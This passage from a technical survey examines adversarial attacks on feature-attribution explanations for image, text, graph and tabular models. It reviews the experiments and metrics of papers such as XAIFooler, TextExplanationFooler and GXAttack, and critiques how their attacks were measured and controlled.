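For explanations that switch features on and off, such as LIME's image maps, the bandwidth also determines which subsets of features matter. Lin and colleagues show that with a very large bandwidth, LIME gives the Banzhaf value, which resembles the Shapley value but weights every subset equally. Their calculations indicate that with a very small bandwidth, it gives the leave-one-out value. For the maximum at (1.00, 0.99), LIME would therefore give (0.505, 0.495) with a very large bandwidth and (0.01, 0) with a very small one. With 10 to 25 features, LIME's default bandwidths gave almost exactly the Banzhaf value.

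### Searching for the largest change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured stability by looking for the nearby input that changes the explanation most for its distance. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For the two inputs to the maximum function, the ratio is 100 for the gradient and 1 for the Shapley values.

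Most explanation methods aren't differentiable from end to end, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimization. This technique fits a statistical model to the ratios it has already computed and uses that model to choose the next input to try. They limited LIME and SHAP to 40 calls each because both are slow, and allowed 200 for the other methods.

They ran four sets of experiments:

- **UCI datasets.** They trained a random forest on each of several standard tables and ran the search for LIME and SHAP on 200 test points (a figure caption gives 100). In an example from the Boston housing data, two extremely close inputs got considerably different explanations.
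- **COMPAS.** This dataset describes criminal defendants and consists of categories, so small continuous changes would mean little. They instead compared pairs of similar defendants among about 600 test examples, using logistic regression as the model, and displayed the pair with the largest ratio.
- **MNIST.** They explained a convolutional network's predictions with LIME, SHAP, four gradient or propagation methods, and occlusion, which covers part of the image and records the change in output. Gaussian noise barely changed the predicted probability but considerably changed the explanations, most dramatically for LIME and occlusion. In the search, small changes affected every method significantly, and LIME most of all.
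- **ImageNet.** The search was too slow for a full test. In one example, the probability of "bull mastiff" changed from 0.7308 to 0.7307 while the gradient map became remarkably different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods like LIME and SHAP are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones.

This conclusion is uncertain because they don't mention fixed seeds or repeated runs. Without either, sampling noise alone could produce a large ratio. Suppose two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.05. If the tester moves the input by 0.1 between runs and the move doesn't affect the explanation, the ratio is still about 0.5. With a move of 0.001, it is about 50. A search for the largest ratio would therefore favor very small moves and samples that happen to produce very different explanations. The gradient-based methods have no sampling noise, so this problem would affect only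 LIME and SHAP.

Noise probably doesn't account for all of the change, since occlusion doesn't use random samples and its maps also changed dramatically. The smaller search budget should, if anything, have made LIME and SHAP look more stable. The ratios also depend on the scale of each method's scores. Doubling the scores doubles the ratio, so a larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean a larger relative change in the explanation.

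The formula also does not require the prediction to stay the same. A random forest's output can jump when a feature crosses one of its thresholds, so some of the largest ratios on the UCI data may come from inputs where the prediction changed too. To turn the search into a prediction-preserving attack, a tester would have to reject inputs that change the prediction and repeat the best remaining ones with new seeds.

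A newer attack on LIME changes the words of a text while keeping its meaning and the model's prediction. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) warns that earlier experiments of this kind may have underestimated LIME's stability, and cites work on LIME's sampling noise.

### A limit on how far the scores can move

For some methods, mathematics can rule out large changes without any search. Lin and colleagues assume that the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. If SHAP fills in absent features with fixed values or background data, the Shapley values then satisfy

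$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\; L\, \|x - x'\|_2$$

The output for any subset of features can change by at most $L\|x-x'\|_2$, because the filled-in values don't depend on the input. Each Shapley value is an average of differences between two such outputs, so it can change by at most twice that amount. The vector of all $d$ Shapley values can therefore change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L\|x-x'\|_2$ in Euclidean distance. The same bound holds for the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out.

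Conditional removal requires two more assumptions. The model's output must stay between $-B$ and $B$, and a constant $M$ must limit how quickly the distribution of the absent features changes as the present ones change. $L + 2BM$ then replaces $L$ in the formula. For two standardized Gaussian features and $B = 1$, a correlation of 0.9 adds about 3 to $L$, and a correlation of 0.99 adds about 10. Strongly related features weaken the guarantee because a small change in one can change the values that SHAP fills in for the other.

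The limit is often too loose to be useful. For the maximum, $L = 1$ and the two inputs are 0.014 apart, so the formula allows a change of 0.04, while the actual change is 0.014. For a model that outputs a probability, the formula gives no information once $L\|x-x'\|_2$ reaches 1, since a probability can't change by more than 1. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are conservative because they use the model's steepest slope anywhere.

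The output of a random forest can jump, so no finite $L$ exists for it and the guarantee doesn't cover the UCI experiments. The theorem also leaves out LIME because its weights are hard to analyze. Lin and colleagues calculated that, at the default bandwidths, LIME amplifies changes in the subset outputs about as much as the Banzhaf value does. But this doesn't make LIME stable when it uses bins. Its scores jumped by 6.67 in the $f(x) = x$ example, even though $L$ is only 1.

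These results favor Shapley values over gradients on a ReLU network. The network's output is Lipschitz continuous, so its Shapley values can't jump, while its gradient can. This doesn't directly contradict Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. $L$ may be very large, and their tests may have included sampling noise, whereas the theorem assumes exact scores.

Lin and colleagues tested the limit on simulated data with a logistic regression model, using 2,500 pairs of original and changed inputs at each size of change. The largest observed changes in the scores stayed below the limit and grew in proportion to $L$. They then trained neural networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$. Stronger weight decay made Shapley values more stable on a table of wine measurements and on three image datasets. On the wine data and MNIST, the result also held for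 rank correlation, so smaller scores alone don't explain it. These tests support the idea that a model's steepness affects how stable the scores are, but all the input changes were random, so they don't show how far an adversary could move the scores.

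## Testing attributions for text

An image test can limit each pixel's change to 8 brightness levels out of 255, but the smallest edit to a text replaces a whole character or word, and one replaced word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A tester therefore can't make text edits harmless just by lowering the limit, and has to check each edit separately.

### What changes when the inputs are words

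A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Gradient-based methods score each number and usually add up these scores to get the word's score. But attackers can't simply follow the gradient as they can with an image, because a slightly shifted embedding may not correspond to any word. Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) give this reason in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* for not reusing image attacks on text.

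Replacing words with synonyms can change a text's meaning. When Atmakuri and colleagues took synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, "doing last year's taxes" became "doing endure year's taxes", because "last" can also be a verb. They also tried hiding the original word and using the language model BERT to fill the gap. BERT's replacements fit the sentence but often had nothing to do with the original word.

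An edit can also change the number of features. A tokenizer may keep a common word as one token but split its rarer synonym into three, so the two attributions have different lengths. The tester then has to merge the fragments' scores into one score per word. If two fragments score 0.6 and −0.4, averaging them gives 0.1, while keeping the score with the largest absolute value gives 0.6. The choice of rule alone can change the ranking of words, so the tester has to keep the rule fixed during a test, along with the reference input.

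For text, LIME treats each distinct word as one feature and deletes all its occurrences together. In an example from *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023), the attack replaced "think" with "thinking" in a tweet that already contained "thinking", which then rose from fifth to first in LIME's ranking. Some of that rise may be legitimate, since the feature now covers two occurrences instead of one.

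### The usual search

Most attacks on text attributions adapt TextFooler, an earlier attack that swaps synonyms to make a classifier return the wrong label. As *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* notes, this includes the earlier tests of LIME. The search usually goes as follows:

1. Rank the words, often by how much the prediction changes when each one is deleted. Skip very common words such as "the".
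2. For the first word on the list, find substitutes with similar embeddings. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, so most attacks use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which keep opposites apart.
3. Discard substitutes with a different part of speech. Many attacks also discard those that change the sentence's meaning too much according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors for comparison.
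4. Run the classifier on each remaining version and discard those with a new label.
5. Compute the attributions, keep the substitute that moves them furthest from the original, and go on to the next word until the budget runs out.

The budget usually limits the share of words that can be changed. Four words with 15 substitutes each can all be replaced in over 50,000 ways, but this search tries only 60 substitutions, so it can easily miss the most damaging edit.

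Suppose a classifier labels "The acting in this film is wonderful" as positive. The attributions, invented for this example, are 0.30 for "acting", 0.10 for "film" and 0.60 for "wonderful". The attacker leaves "wonderful" alone because it has the highest score, and starts with "acting".

| Substitute for "acting" | Result of the checks | New scores, in the same order | Distance from the original |
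|---|---|---|---|
| temporary | Rejected, wrong part of speech | | |
| pretending | Rejected, label becomes negative | | |
| performance | Passes | 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.07 |
| playing | Passes | 0.45, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.31 |

The attacker keeps "playing" and then replaces "film" with "movie", which gives scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, at a distance of 0.49. "The playing in this movie is wonderful" is still classified as positive, but "wonderful" has dropped from first to third. The attack replaced only two words, but that is 29 percent of the sentence. "Playing" also passed every check, although a reader might think it refers to the music.

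### Attacks on gradient-based attributions

In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this kind of search to attack integrated gradients and LIME. They tested DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two language models fine-tuned as classifiers, on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), AG News (news items on four topics) and IMDB (whole film reviews). One version of the attack maximizes the Euclidean distance between the attributions for the original and perturbed text, and another shifts the attributions' center of mass along the sentence.

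As a control, they also picked substitutions at random. For the Euclidean version of the attack, the table shows the average rank correlation between the integrated gradients before and after the substitutions when fewer than 10 percent of the words changed.

| Dataset | DistilBERT, attack | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, attack | RoBERTa, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
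| AG News | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Sinha and colleagues emphasize that the correlation falls by over 20 percent when less than 10 percent of the words change. But random substitutions produced a drop more than half as large as the attack's in every case in the table, and 94 percent as large for DistilBERT on IMDB. Integrated gradients are clearly sensitive to synonyms here, but only the SST-2 results are good evidence that the attack lowers the correlation much more than random substitutions do.

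They also tested a BERT model trained on adversarial examples. Its attributions were the least stable of the three, with a correlation of 0.38 on AG News under attack and 0.63 under random substitution. They report no results for an ordinarily trained BERT, so it isn't clear whether adversarial training caused the instability.

The attack preserves the label but not necessarily the confidence. After four substitutions in SST-2 sentences, DistilBERT's average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.82. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick" and confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57, so some change in the attributions was probably justified. Lower confidence can't fully explain the changes in attributions, because RoBERTa's attributions changed about as much while its average confidence stayed at 0.98.

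A more basic problem is that many of the edited sentences don't keep their meaning. "It's a charming and often affecting journey" became "it's a beautifull and often afflicted rook". I doubt any reader would call that change insignificant, and attributions that stayed the same would themselves be suspicious.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*. Their attack, TextExplanationFooler, uses only the model's outputs and attributions. It ranks words by how much the attributions change when each word is masked, then tries 15 substitutes per word. They tested it on five datasets (AG News, IMDB, Yelp reviews, short film reviews and a collection of real and fake news) and six kinds of model, from a small convolutional network to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The attributions were gradients, integrated gradients and, where the model had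 them, attention weights.

For every combination, the attack lowered the correlation between old and new attributions more than random synonyms did. No kind of model was clearly the most stable for the two gradient methods. The transformers' attention weights were more stable than the other attributions, though BERT's attention weights changed more in later layers than in earlier ones.

Ivankay and colleagues also randomized the two steps of the search, one at a time. The attack worked almost as well when it chose words in random order but still picked the best substitutes. With random substitutes, it worked only slightly better than a fully random attack, even when it chose words in the best order. So most of the effect came from the choice of substitutes, and the attack does not depend on replacing the most important words.

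Perturbations made for one model and attribution method also worked on others. In some cases they lowered the average correlation by about 0.4 more than random synonyms did, with around 10 percent of the words changed. They were much weaker than perturbations made for the target.

Another version of the attack needs no queries when it runs. Ivankay and colleagues attacked half of the test data, made a fixed list of the most frequent substitutions and applied it to the other half. The list lowered the correlations, but they built it from attacks on all their models and attribution methods, apparently including the ones they then tested. The result is therefore weaker evidence about an unknown model than a test on a model that wasn't used to build the list. The substitutions are also poor synonyms. In news items, "Reuters" becomes "Goldman" and "oil" becomes "tar". In one example of the direct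 attack, "Rumsfeld" becomes "Clinton", so the sentence makes a claim about a different politician.

### Dividing by how noticeable the edit is

In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) address the problem of bad substitutions by building it into the score. Like the local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, their score divides the change in the attributions by the size of the change in the input:

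$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{d\big(A(\tilde{s}),\, A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde{s},\, s)}$$

Here $s$ is the original text, $\tilde{s}$ is an edited text with the same label, and $A$ gives the attributions. The numerator is $(1 - r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation. The denominator comes either from a sentence encoder or from the increase in perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under a language model. A high $k$ means a barely noticeable edit changed the attributions a lot.

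The paper's own attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, gets its substitutes from a language model that fills in hidden words. In "press the delete key", it replaced "press" with "hit", while TextExplanationFooler replaced it with "newspaper". The first edit lowered the correlation between attributions to −0.05 with a similarity in meaning of 0.98, giving a $k$ of 30. The second left a correlation of 0.6 with a similarity of 0.8, giving a $k$ of 1.1. The first edit sensibly gets the higher score, since it changed the attributions more and the meaning less. Across most models, attribution methods and datasets, the new attack raised $k$ by 30 to 50 percent when text changes were measured with a sentence encoder, and by 50 to 150 percent when they were measured with perplexity.

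A high $k$ can come from a very small denominator, as with the Lipschitz estimate. The perplexity version has a worse problem because its denominator, as written, is negative whenever an edit makes the text more fluent, and the ratio then has no sensible meaning. A tester should report both distances as well as their ratio.

The sentence encoder can also miss changes of fact. In a sports story, the new attack replaced "Ben vs. the streak" with "Ben vs. the Steelers". The edited text scored 0.97 for similarity, even though Ben Roethlisberger was the Steelers' quarterback. Fluent substitutes are harder to notice than awkward ones like "newspaper the delete key", but they aren't necessarily closer in meaning, so people need to check a sample of the edits.

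### Attacking LIME without touching the top words

Burger, Chen and Le designed their attack, XAIFooler, to address two objections they had to the work of Sinha and colleagues. The earlier test used only 500 random samples per LIME explanation, which they argue greatly overstates LIME's instability. It also allowed changes to the most important words, and changing those words naturally changes the explanation.

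They first measured how much LIME varies on an unchanged text. Using between 1,000 and 7,000 samples instead of the default 5,000 gave explanations that were on average 82 percent similar to the default explanation for tweets, 84 percent for descriptions of medical symptoms and 71.5 percent for IMDB reviews. They then set the number of samples for each dataset high enough for this variation to level off.

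XAIFooler leaves the top words in place and looks for substitutions among the other words. It compares explanations with rank-biased overlap, which averages the proportion of words that two lists have in common in their top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, giving more weight to the top of the list. In one example, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved the "joint" in "joint pain" from third place to eleventh, while the predicted diagnosis stayed the same. Neither edit changes a symptom, so this is a much better demonstration than the "afflicted rook" example.

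The table shows the average share of top words that stayed in the top group for DistilBERT.

| Dataset | Unchanged text, LIME run again | Random synonyms | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, top 5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Symptoms, top 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Tweets, top 2 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Burger and colleagues conclude that LIME is unstable beyond its sampling noise, and the symptom data support this well. On IMDB, however, 17 of the 25 percentage points lost under attack are also lost when the text is unchanged. On the tweets, random synonyms changed the explanations as much as the attack did. The random control may have had an advantage because it could replace top words, which automatically removes them from the explanation.

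The limit on changes was also loose for the tweets. XAIFooler could change up to 10 percent of the words or three words, whichever was greater. The average tweet had only 11 words, so three changes would alter about 27 percent of it, which is hard to call a small change.

### Scores that hide or exaggerate a change

Sinha and colleagues set every negative rank correlation to zero before averaging, because they consider negative values meaningless and likely to pull the average down spuriously. But a negative correlation means that the order has at least partly reversed, which a stability test should detect. Suppose one edit leaves a correlation of 0.6 and another reverses the ranking completely, for a correlation of −1. Setting the −1 to zero raises the average from −0.20 to 0.30. It also makes a full reversal indistinguishable from a ranking unrelated to the original.

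Clipping raises the chance level too. If the same three words appear in a random new order, the correlation averages 0 without clipping and 0.33 with it. For two words, the clipped correlation averages 0.50. XAIFooler's rank score uses the same clipping on the top two, three or five words, so the shares of surviving words in the table above are easier to interpret than that score.

Other choices make attributions look less stable than they are. Atmakuri and colleagues tested integrated gradients for a RoBERTa classifier on 872 SST-2 sentences. They counted an attack as successful if the predicted label stayed the same but the cosine similarity between the attributions fell below a threshold. Misspelling succeeded for 86.0 percent of the sentences, synonym substitution for 67.1 percent, changes of word form such as tense for 39.5 percent, and deletion for 32.1 percent.

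These figures don't show that misspellings are the most disruptive kind of edit, because the misspelling attack changed the word with the highest positive score, while the deletion attack removed the words with the lowest scores. In one sentence, "astounding" became "astoumding". If the model doesn't recognize the misspelled word and relies on the rest of the sentence, the word's score should fall. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the attribution may have moved to other words.

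A tester can check whether the model still uses a misspelled word by deleting the word from both versions of the sentence. If deleting "astounding" lowers the logit by 3 and deleting "astoumding" lowers it by 0.2, the model has stopped using the word, and a lower attribution is at least partly correct. A fairer comparison would also misspell words with low attribution scores. XAIFooler changes attributions without replacing important words, but when an attack does replace them, a high success rate is hard to interpret.

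Synonyms cause a similar problem in scores that compare lists of words. If "worried" becomes "alarmed" and keeps its place in the explanation, an exact comparison counts one word as lost and another as new. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) gives partial credit for such pairs. In one example, two seven-word explanations shared four words, and the other three had been replaced by near-synonyms. The Jaccard index (shared words divided by all distinct words) was 4/10, or 0.40. With credit for the synonyms, it rose to 0.64.

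Burger applied this correction to attacks on LIME for DistilBERT classifiers. How much of the instability seemed to come from the score depended on what counted as a synonym. With word embeddings, the success rate under the Jaccard index, averaged over four thresholds for success, fell from 0.54 to 0.01 for tweets and from 0.64 to 0.08 for symptom descriptions. But embeddings can give some credit even to unrelated words. With WordNet's fixed lists of synonyms, the rates fell only to 0.34 and 0.28.

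The attack also targeted the uncorrected score, so the corrected rates have the same limitation as the tolerant pixel scores of Kamath and colleagues.

The test's result can depend on the choice of score. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, ran the same search with the same thresholds but different scores. The attack succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of cases with a score they call Kendall's tau, and in 0 to 28 percent with a version of rank-biased overlap that spreads its weight further down the list.

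The first result follows from the similarity formula, which counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, not the pairs of words that change order. Moving the last word of a ten-word list to the top changes all ten positions, so the formula gives a similarity of 0. The usual Kendall correlation would be 0.6, because 36 of the 45 pairs keep their order.

Stricter thresholds for success also led to worse text. To bring similarity down to 30 percent in one symptom description, the attack changed "having headaches" to "assuming headaches" and "pain relievers" to "agony relievers". A success rate is hard to interpret without examples of the successful edits.

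### When the output is generated text

All of these experiments test attacks on classifiers. Even the 2025 tests used DistilBERT, and the transformers in the second study by Ivankay and colleagues had only about 110 to 125 million parameters. The results therefore don't establish whether the effect persists when a large language model generates text.

Such a test first needs a new definition of an unchanged prediction. A classifier either keeps its label or doesn't, but one changed word in a prompt can alter the wording of an answer without altering its meaning. The tester could hold the original answer $y$ fixed and attribute its log-probability given the prompt $x$:

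$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. An attack meant to change the saliency map but not the prediction would have to keep every term nearly constant, because the total could stay the same while one token's log-probability fell sharply and another's rose. The tester should also check that the model still generates the same answer to the edited prompt with random sampling switched off.

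For a 100-word prompt and a 20-token answer, attributing the whole answer gives 100 scores, one per prompt word, while attributing each answer token separately gives 2,000. A word such as "not" might matter a lot for one token and hardly at all for the other 19, so an attack could change the attribution for that token while barely affecting the average over all 20.

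## Testing attributions for graphs and tabular data

An edge in a graph either exists or doesn't, so the smallest possible change is a whole unit, as it is in text. Tables mix binary fields with ordinary numbers, and many combinations of values could never occur in a real record. For both graphs and tables, a limit on the number or size of changes is a poor guide to whether the changes are small in practice.

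### What a graph explainer returns

A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, such as social media accounts connected by friendships. A graph neural network (GNN) predicts a label for one node ("malicious account") or for a whole graph ("this molecule causes mutations"). *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer works. Every node receives a message from each neighbor, usually the neighbor's current feature vector. The network takes the sum, average or maximum of these messages and uses learned weights to turn the result into the node's new vector. After two layers, the prediction for a node depends only on nodes up to two edges away.

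GNNExplainer looks for the edges behind one prediction. It gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, which scales the messages that pass along the edge, and adjusts the values by gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \ell\big(f(G_M),\, y\big) + \mathcal{C}(M)$$

$G_M$ is the graph with its edges scaled by the mask $M$. The first term is small when the model still predicts the label $y$, and the second penalizes large masks, so the mask values of edges that don't help the prediction shrink toward 0. The $k$ edges with the highest mask values form the explanatory subgraph. PGExplainer uses a similar loss but trains a separate network to produce the masks, and GSAT uses randomly sampled attention weights.

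A small example, adapted from one by Liu and colleagues, shows how new edges can change an explanation while the prediction stays exactly the same. Suppose a one-layer GNN adds up its messages, and a node's edges A and B contribute 1.0 and 0.8 to the logit. An attacker adds edges C and D, which contribute 2.0 and −2.0. The logit is 1.8 before and after. Whether the explanation changes depends on how the explainer picks its two edges:

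| Rule for choosing two edges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient, ignoring sign | A, B | C, D |
| Highest probability for the label | A, B | A, C |
| Closest match to the full model's logit | A, B | A, B |

In the original example, C and D are existing neighbors whose features change, and Liu and colleagues consider them irrelevant to the prediction. But deleting C alone would lower the logit to −0.2 and flip the label, so an explanation that includes C isn't simply wrong.

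*ATEX-CF* (2026) defines an explanation of this kind as a subgraph on which the model makes the same prediction as on the full graph. Many subgraphs can meet this condition. After the change, A, B or C alone would be enough for a positive logit, so an attacker has many options for replacing one adequate explanation with another.

### Changing the explanation with a few edges

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, imagine a GNN that flags an account as malicious and an explainer that points to its suspicious contacts. If the account's owner adds connections to ordinary users and the GNN still flags the account, the explainer may point to those users, and a moderator may flag them too.

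Let $E$ be the original edges and $E_S$ the explanatory ones, with tildes for the same sets after the attack. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\tilde E} \; |E_S \setminus \tilde E_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_S \subseteq \tilde E, \;\; |E \,\triangle\, \tilde E| \le \xi, \;\; \Lambda(G, \tilde G) < \tau, \;\; f(\tilde G) = y$$

The first condition stops the attacker from deleting the explanatory edges. The second limits the number of added and deleted edges to a budget $\xi$. The third requires the two graphs to have similar degree distributions, and the last requires the label to stay the same.

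Their attacker knows the explainer's loss and the edges it returned, but not the mask values or how the explainer was trained. The search still uses gradients of a loss that contains the GNN, so the attacker would ordinarily need the GNN itself or a good copy. The loss-based attack works as follows:

1. Hold the mask values of the explanatory edges at a constant, 0.7 by default.
2. Give every other existing edge an adjustable value and minimize the explainer's loss. The edges with the highest values become candidates for deletion.
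3. Give every missing edge an adjustable value and maximize the loss. The edges with the highest values become candidates for addition.
4. Try every split of the budget. With a budget of two, these are two deletions, two additions, or one of each.
5. Discard any graph that changes the label or fails the distribution test. Run the explainer on the rest, and keep the graph that loses the most explanatory edges.

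Before step 5, this search doesn't measure what happens to the explanatory edges. The deduction-based attack corrects this by using a different loss in steps 2 and 3:

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}(M) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\mathcal{L}(M;\, \beta_i) - \mathcal{L}(M;\, 0)\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}(M; \beta)$ is the explainer's loss with every explanatory edge set to $\beta$. The attacker can't see the values these edges take while the explainer learns its mask, so the attack tries 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Suppose turning the explanatory edges on lowers the loss by 0.5 on average. Gradient descent will then raise their mask values. If a new edge reduces this drop to 0.1, gradient descent pushes those values up less strongly, and other edges may end up with higher values. The attack therefore adds edges that make the drop smaller and deletes edges that make it larger.

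Li, Pang and colleagues tested both attacks on a standard GNN, using three synthetic graphs and three real datasets: molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria (MUTAG), Reddit discussion threads, and a network of Amazon products that customers buy together. They used 40 cases from each dataset. The attacks could change up to two edges for molecules and threads, and up to ten for products. The table gives the average percentage of explanatory edges that dropped out of the explanation.

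| Explainer and dataset | Random edits | Loss-based | Deduction-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, molecules | 34.6 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| GNNExplainer, threads | 33.3 | 48.0 | 48.1 |
| GNNExplainer, products | 21.1 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| PGExplainer, molecules | 44.7 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| PGExplainer, products | 7.7 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| GSAT, molecules | 26.1 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| GSAT, threads | 26.8 | 50.3 | 57.4 |
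| GSAT, products | 11.9 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Both attacks did clearly better than random edits under the same constraints, which is good evidence that the choice of edges matters. But for PGExplainer on molecules, random edits produced over two-thirds of the attack's effect. Some of that may come from random sampling, which PGExplainer and GSAT use to learn their masks. The comparison doesn't include rerunning the explainer on the unchanged graph, so the size of this variation is unknown.

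The score also counts an explanatory edge as lost when a newly added edge replaces it, even though the added edge may belong in the explanation if the model uses it. For the products, the explanation had 25 edges and the attacker could add ten, so new edges alone could displace 40 percent of it, about as much as the attacks achieved. Replacement explains less of the result for threads, because two new edges can take only two of the ten places, yet about half of the original edges dropped out.

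Graphs made to fool one explainer also affected others. On molecules, the deduction-based attack replaced 53.5 percent of the edges chosen by a gradient-based explainer it hadn't targeted, compared with 17.7 percent for random edits. The attack was weaker when the attacker had to guess the explainer's loss. Li, Pang and colleagues say that this version still beats their simple baselines, but for PGExplainer on molecules it replaced 49.0 percent of the edges, while a baseline that deletes the non-explanatory edges with the highest mask values replaced 55.6 percent.

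### Optimizing the flips directly

Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, assume an attacker who knows everything about the GNN and the explainer. Their attack, GXAttack, gives each pair of nodes a probability of being flipped, where a flip deletes an existing edge or adds a missing one. Gradient ascent adjusts these probabilities to maximize

$$\sum_{c} p_c \ln \hat p_c \;+\; \beta\,\big(1 - \cos(M, \hat M)\big)$$

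$p_c$ and $\hat p_c$ are the probabilities of class $c$ before and after the change, and $M$ and $\hat M$ are the edge scores. The first term is highest when the predictions don't change, and the second is higher when the explanation changes. After 100 steps, the attack samples the actual flips from the learned probabilities, up to 15 (10 on the smallest graph).

The GXAttack experiments targeted PGExplainer on seven synthetic graphs with 59 to 1,018 nodes. The true explanations are known because the graph generator builds in small patterns, shaped like houses or circles, that determine the labels. The score is the Jaccard index between the explanation's edges and those of the true pattern. GXAttack flipped between three and seven edges on average and lowered the score on every graph. The largest drop was from 0.64 to 0.38, and the smallest was from 0.31 to 0.22.

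The labels changed for at most 0.2 percent of nodes. But the probability of the predicted class moved by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, so some of the change in the explanations may be legitimate.

Another part of the drop probably comes from the score itself. Li, Geisler and colleagues also tested an explainer that picks edges at random, without using the model, on the attacked graphs. Its score fell by 21 to 44 percent on six graphs, compared with 30 to 46 percent for PGExplainer. Because the attack can't affect how this explainer picks edges, its score more likely fell because the edge flips changed which edges were available. An explainer can't return a pattern edge that the attack has deleted, and because each explainer returns a quarter of the edges, added edges also increase the number of wrong ones it returns.

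It is also unclear how much the optimization contributes, because changing $\beta$ from 0.000001 to 10 made almost no difference, even though the objective barely rewards changing the explanation at the low end.

The random controls don't settle this. Flipping 15 random edges hardly affected the score on six of the seven graphs, but a graph of 299 nodes has 44,551 pairs of nodes, so few random flips land near the target node. On the same graph, randomly rewiring 16 edges near the target lowered the average score from 0.64 to 0.05, but it also changed the label for 20 percent of nodes. If both figures cover the same nodes, those that kept their label scored at most 0.06 on average. In that case, random rewiring lowered the score more than GXAttack did even for nodes that kept their label, though it used nearly three times as many changes and could also delete pattern edges.

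### When one edge is a large change

A budget of a few edges can change much of a node's neighborhood, because many nodes have only a few neighbors. The average node in the GXAttack graphs has 2.6 to 3.9 neighbors. In the nine real networks that Liu and colleagues used, the number of edges per node ranged from 2.2 for PubMed, a citation network, to 42 for a network of computer products on Amazon. If the GNN averages its messages, a new neighbor supplies a third of the average for a node that had two neighbors, but only 1/43 for a node that had 42. This fits the finding by Li, Geisler and colleagues that nodes with more neighbors were harder to attack.

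The distribution test used by Li, Pang and colleagues compares whole graphs, so it can't detect a local change such as doubling one node's neighbors. In a graph with thousands of edges, an attacker can do this while barely altering the overall distribution.

The meaning of an edge also matters. Gaining an online friend doesn't make someone a different person, but adding a bond to a molecule makes it a different molecule, or a chemically impossible one. It may no longer cause mutations, even if the model still predicts that it does. Unfortunately, the two attacks in the table had their largest effects on molecules.

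A tester can account for scale by reporting the budget as a share of the target's neighborhood. For the noise control, the tester should make the same number of random edits within the part of the graph that affects the prediction, and discard any that change the label.

### Which table entries can change

A row in a table may contain numbers, yes-or-no flags and categories. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) let each feature change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. For a flag that is 1 in half of the records, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the flag could move from 0 to 0.15, a value no real record has. One of their network-traffic datasets stores the protocol as an arbitrary integer code, so a small change in the code doesn't necessarily give a similar protocol.

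Fields can also constrain each other. A network connection that carries 15,000 bytes in 10 packets averages 1,500 bytes per packet, the usual maximum on Ethernet. If an attack lowers the packet count to 7 without changing the bytes, the average rises to 2,143, which ordinary Ethernet can't carry. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that their attacks ignore such dependencies.

Even a valid change may be impossible to make in practice. Someone who builds a phishing page chooses its web address and layout, but a loan applicant who can pay off a debt can't become ten years younger. A tester should keep unchangeable fields such as age fixed, give flags and categories only legal values, recalculate any derived fields, and then check the prediction. Comparing pairs of similar real records, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did with COMPAS, avoids impossible rows but limits the test to changes found in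 the data.

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) evaluates attacks partly by how many altered records have an unusual SHAP value for at least one feature. This measure makes sense for ordinary adversarial examples, but using it to filter records in a test of attributions would tend to remove those whose attributions changed most.

### Why tree models need a different search

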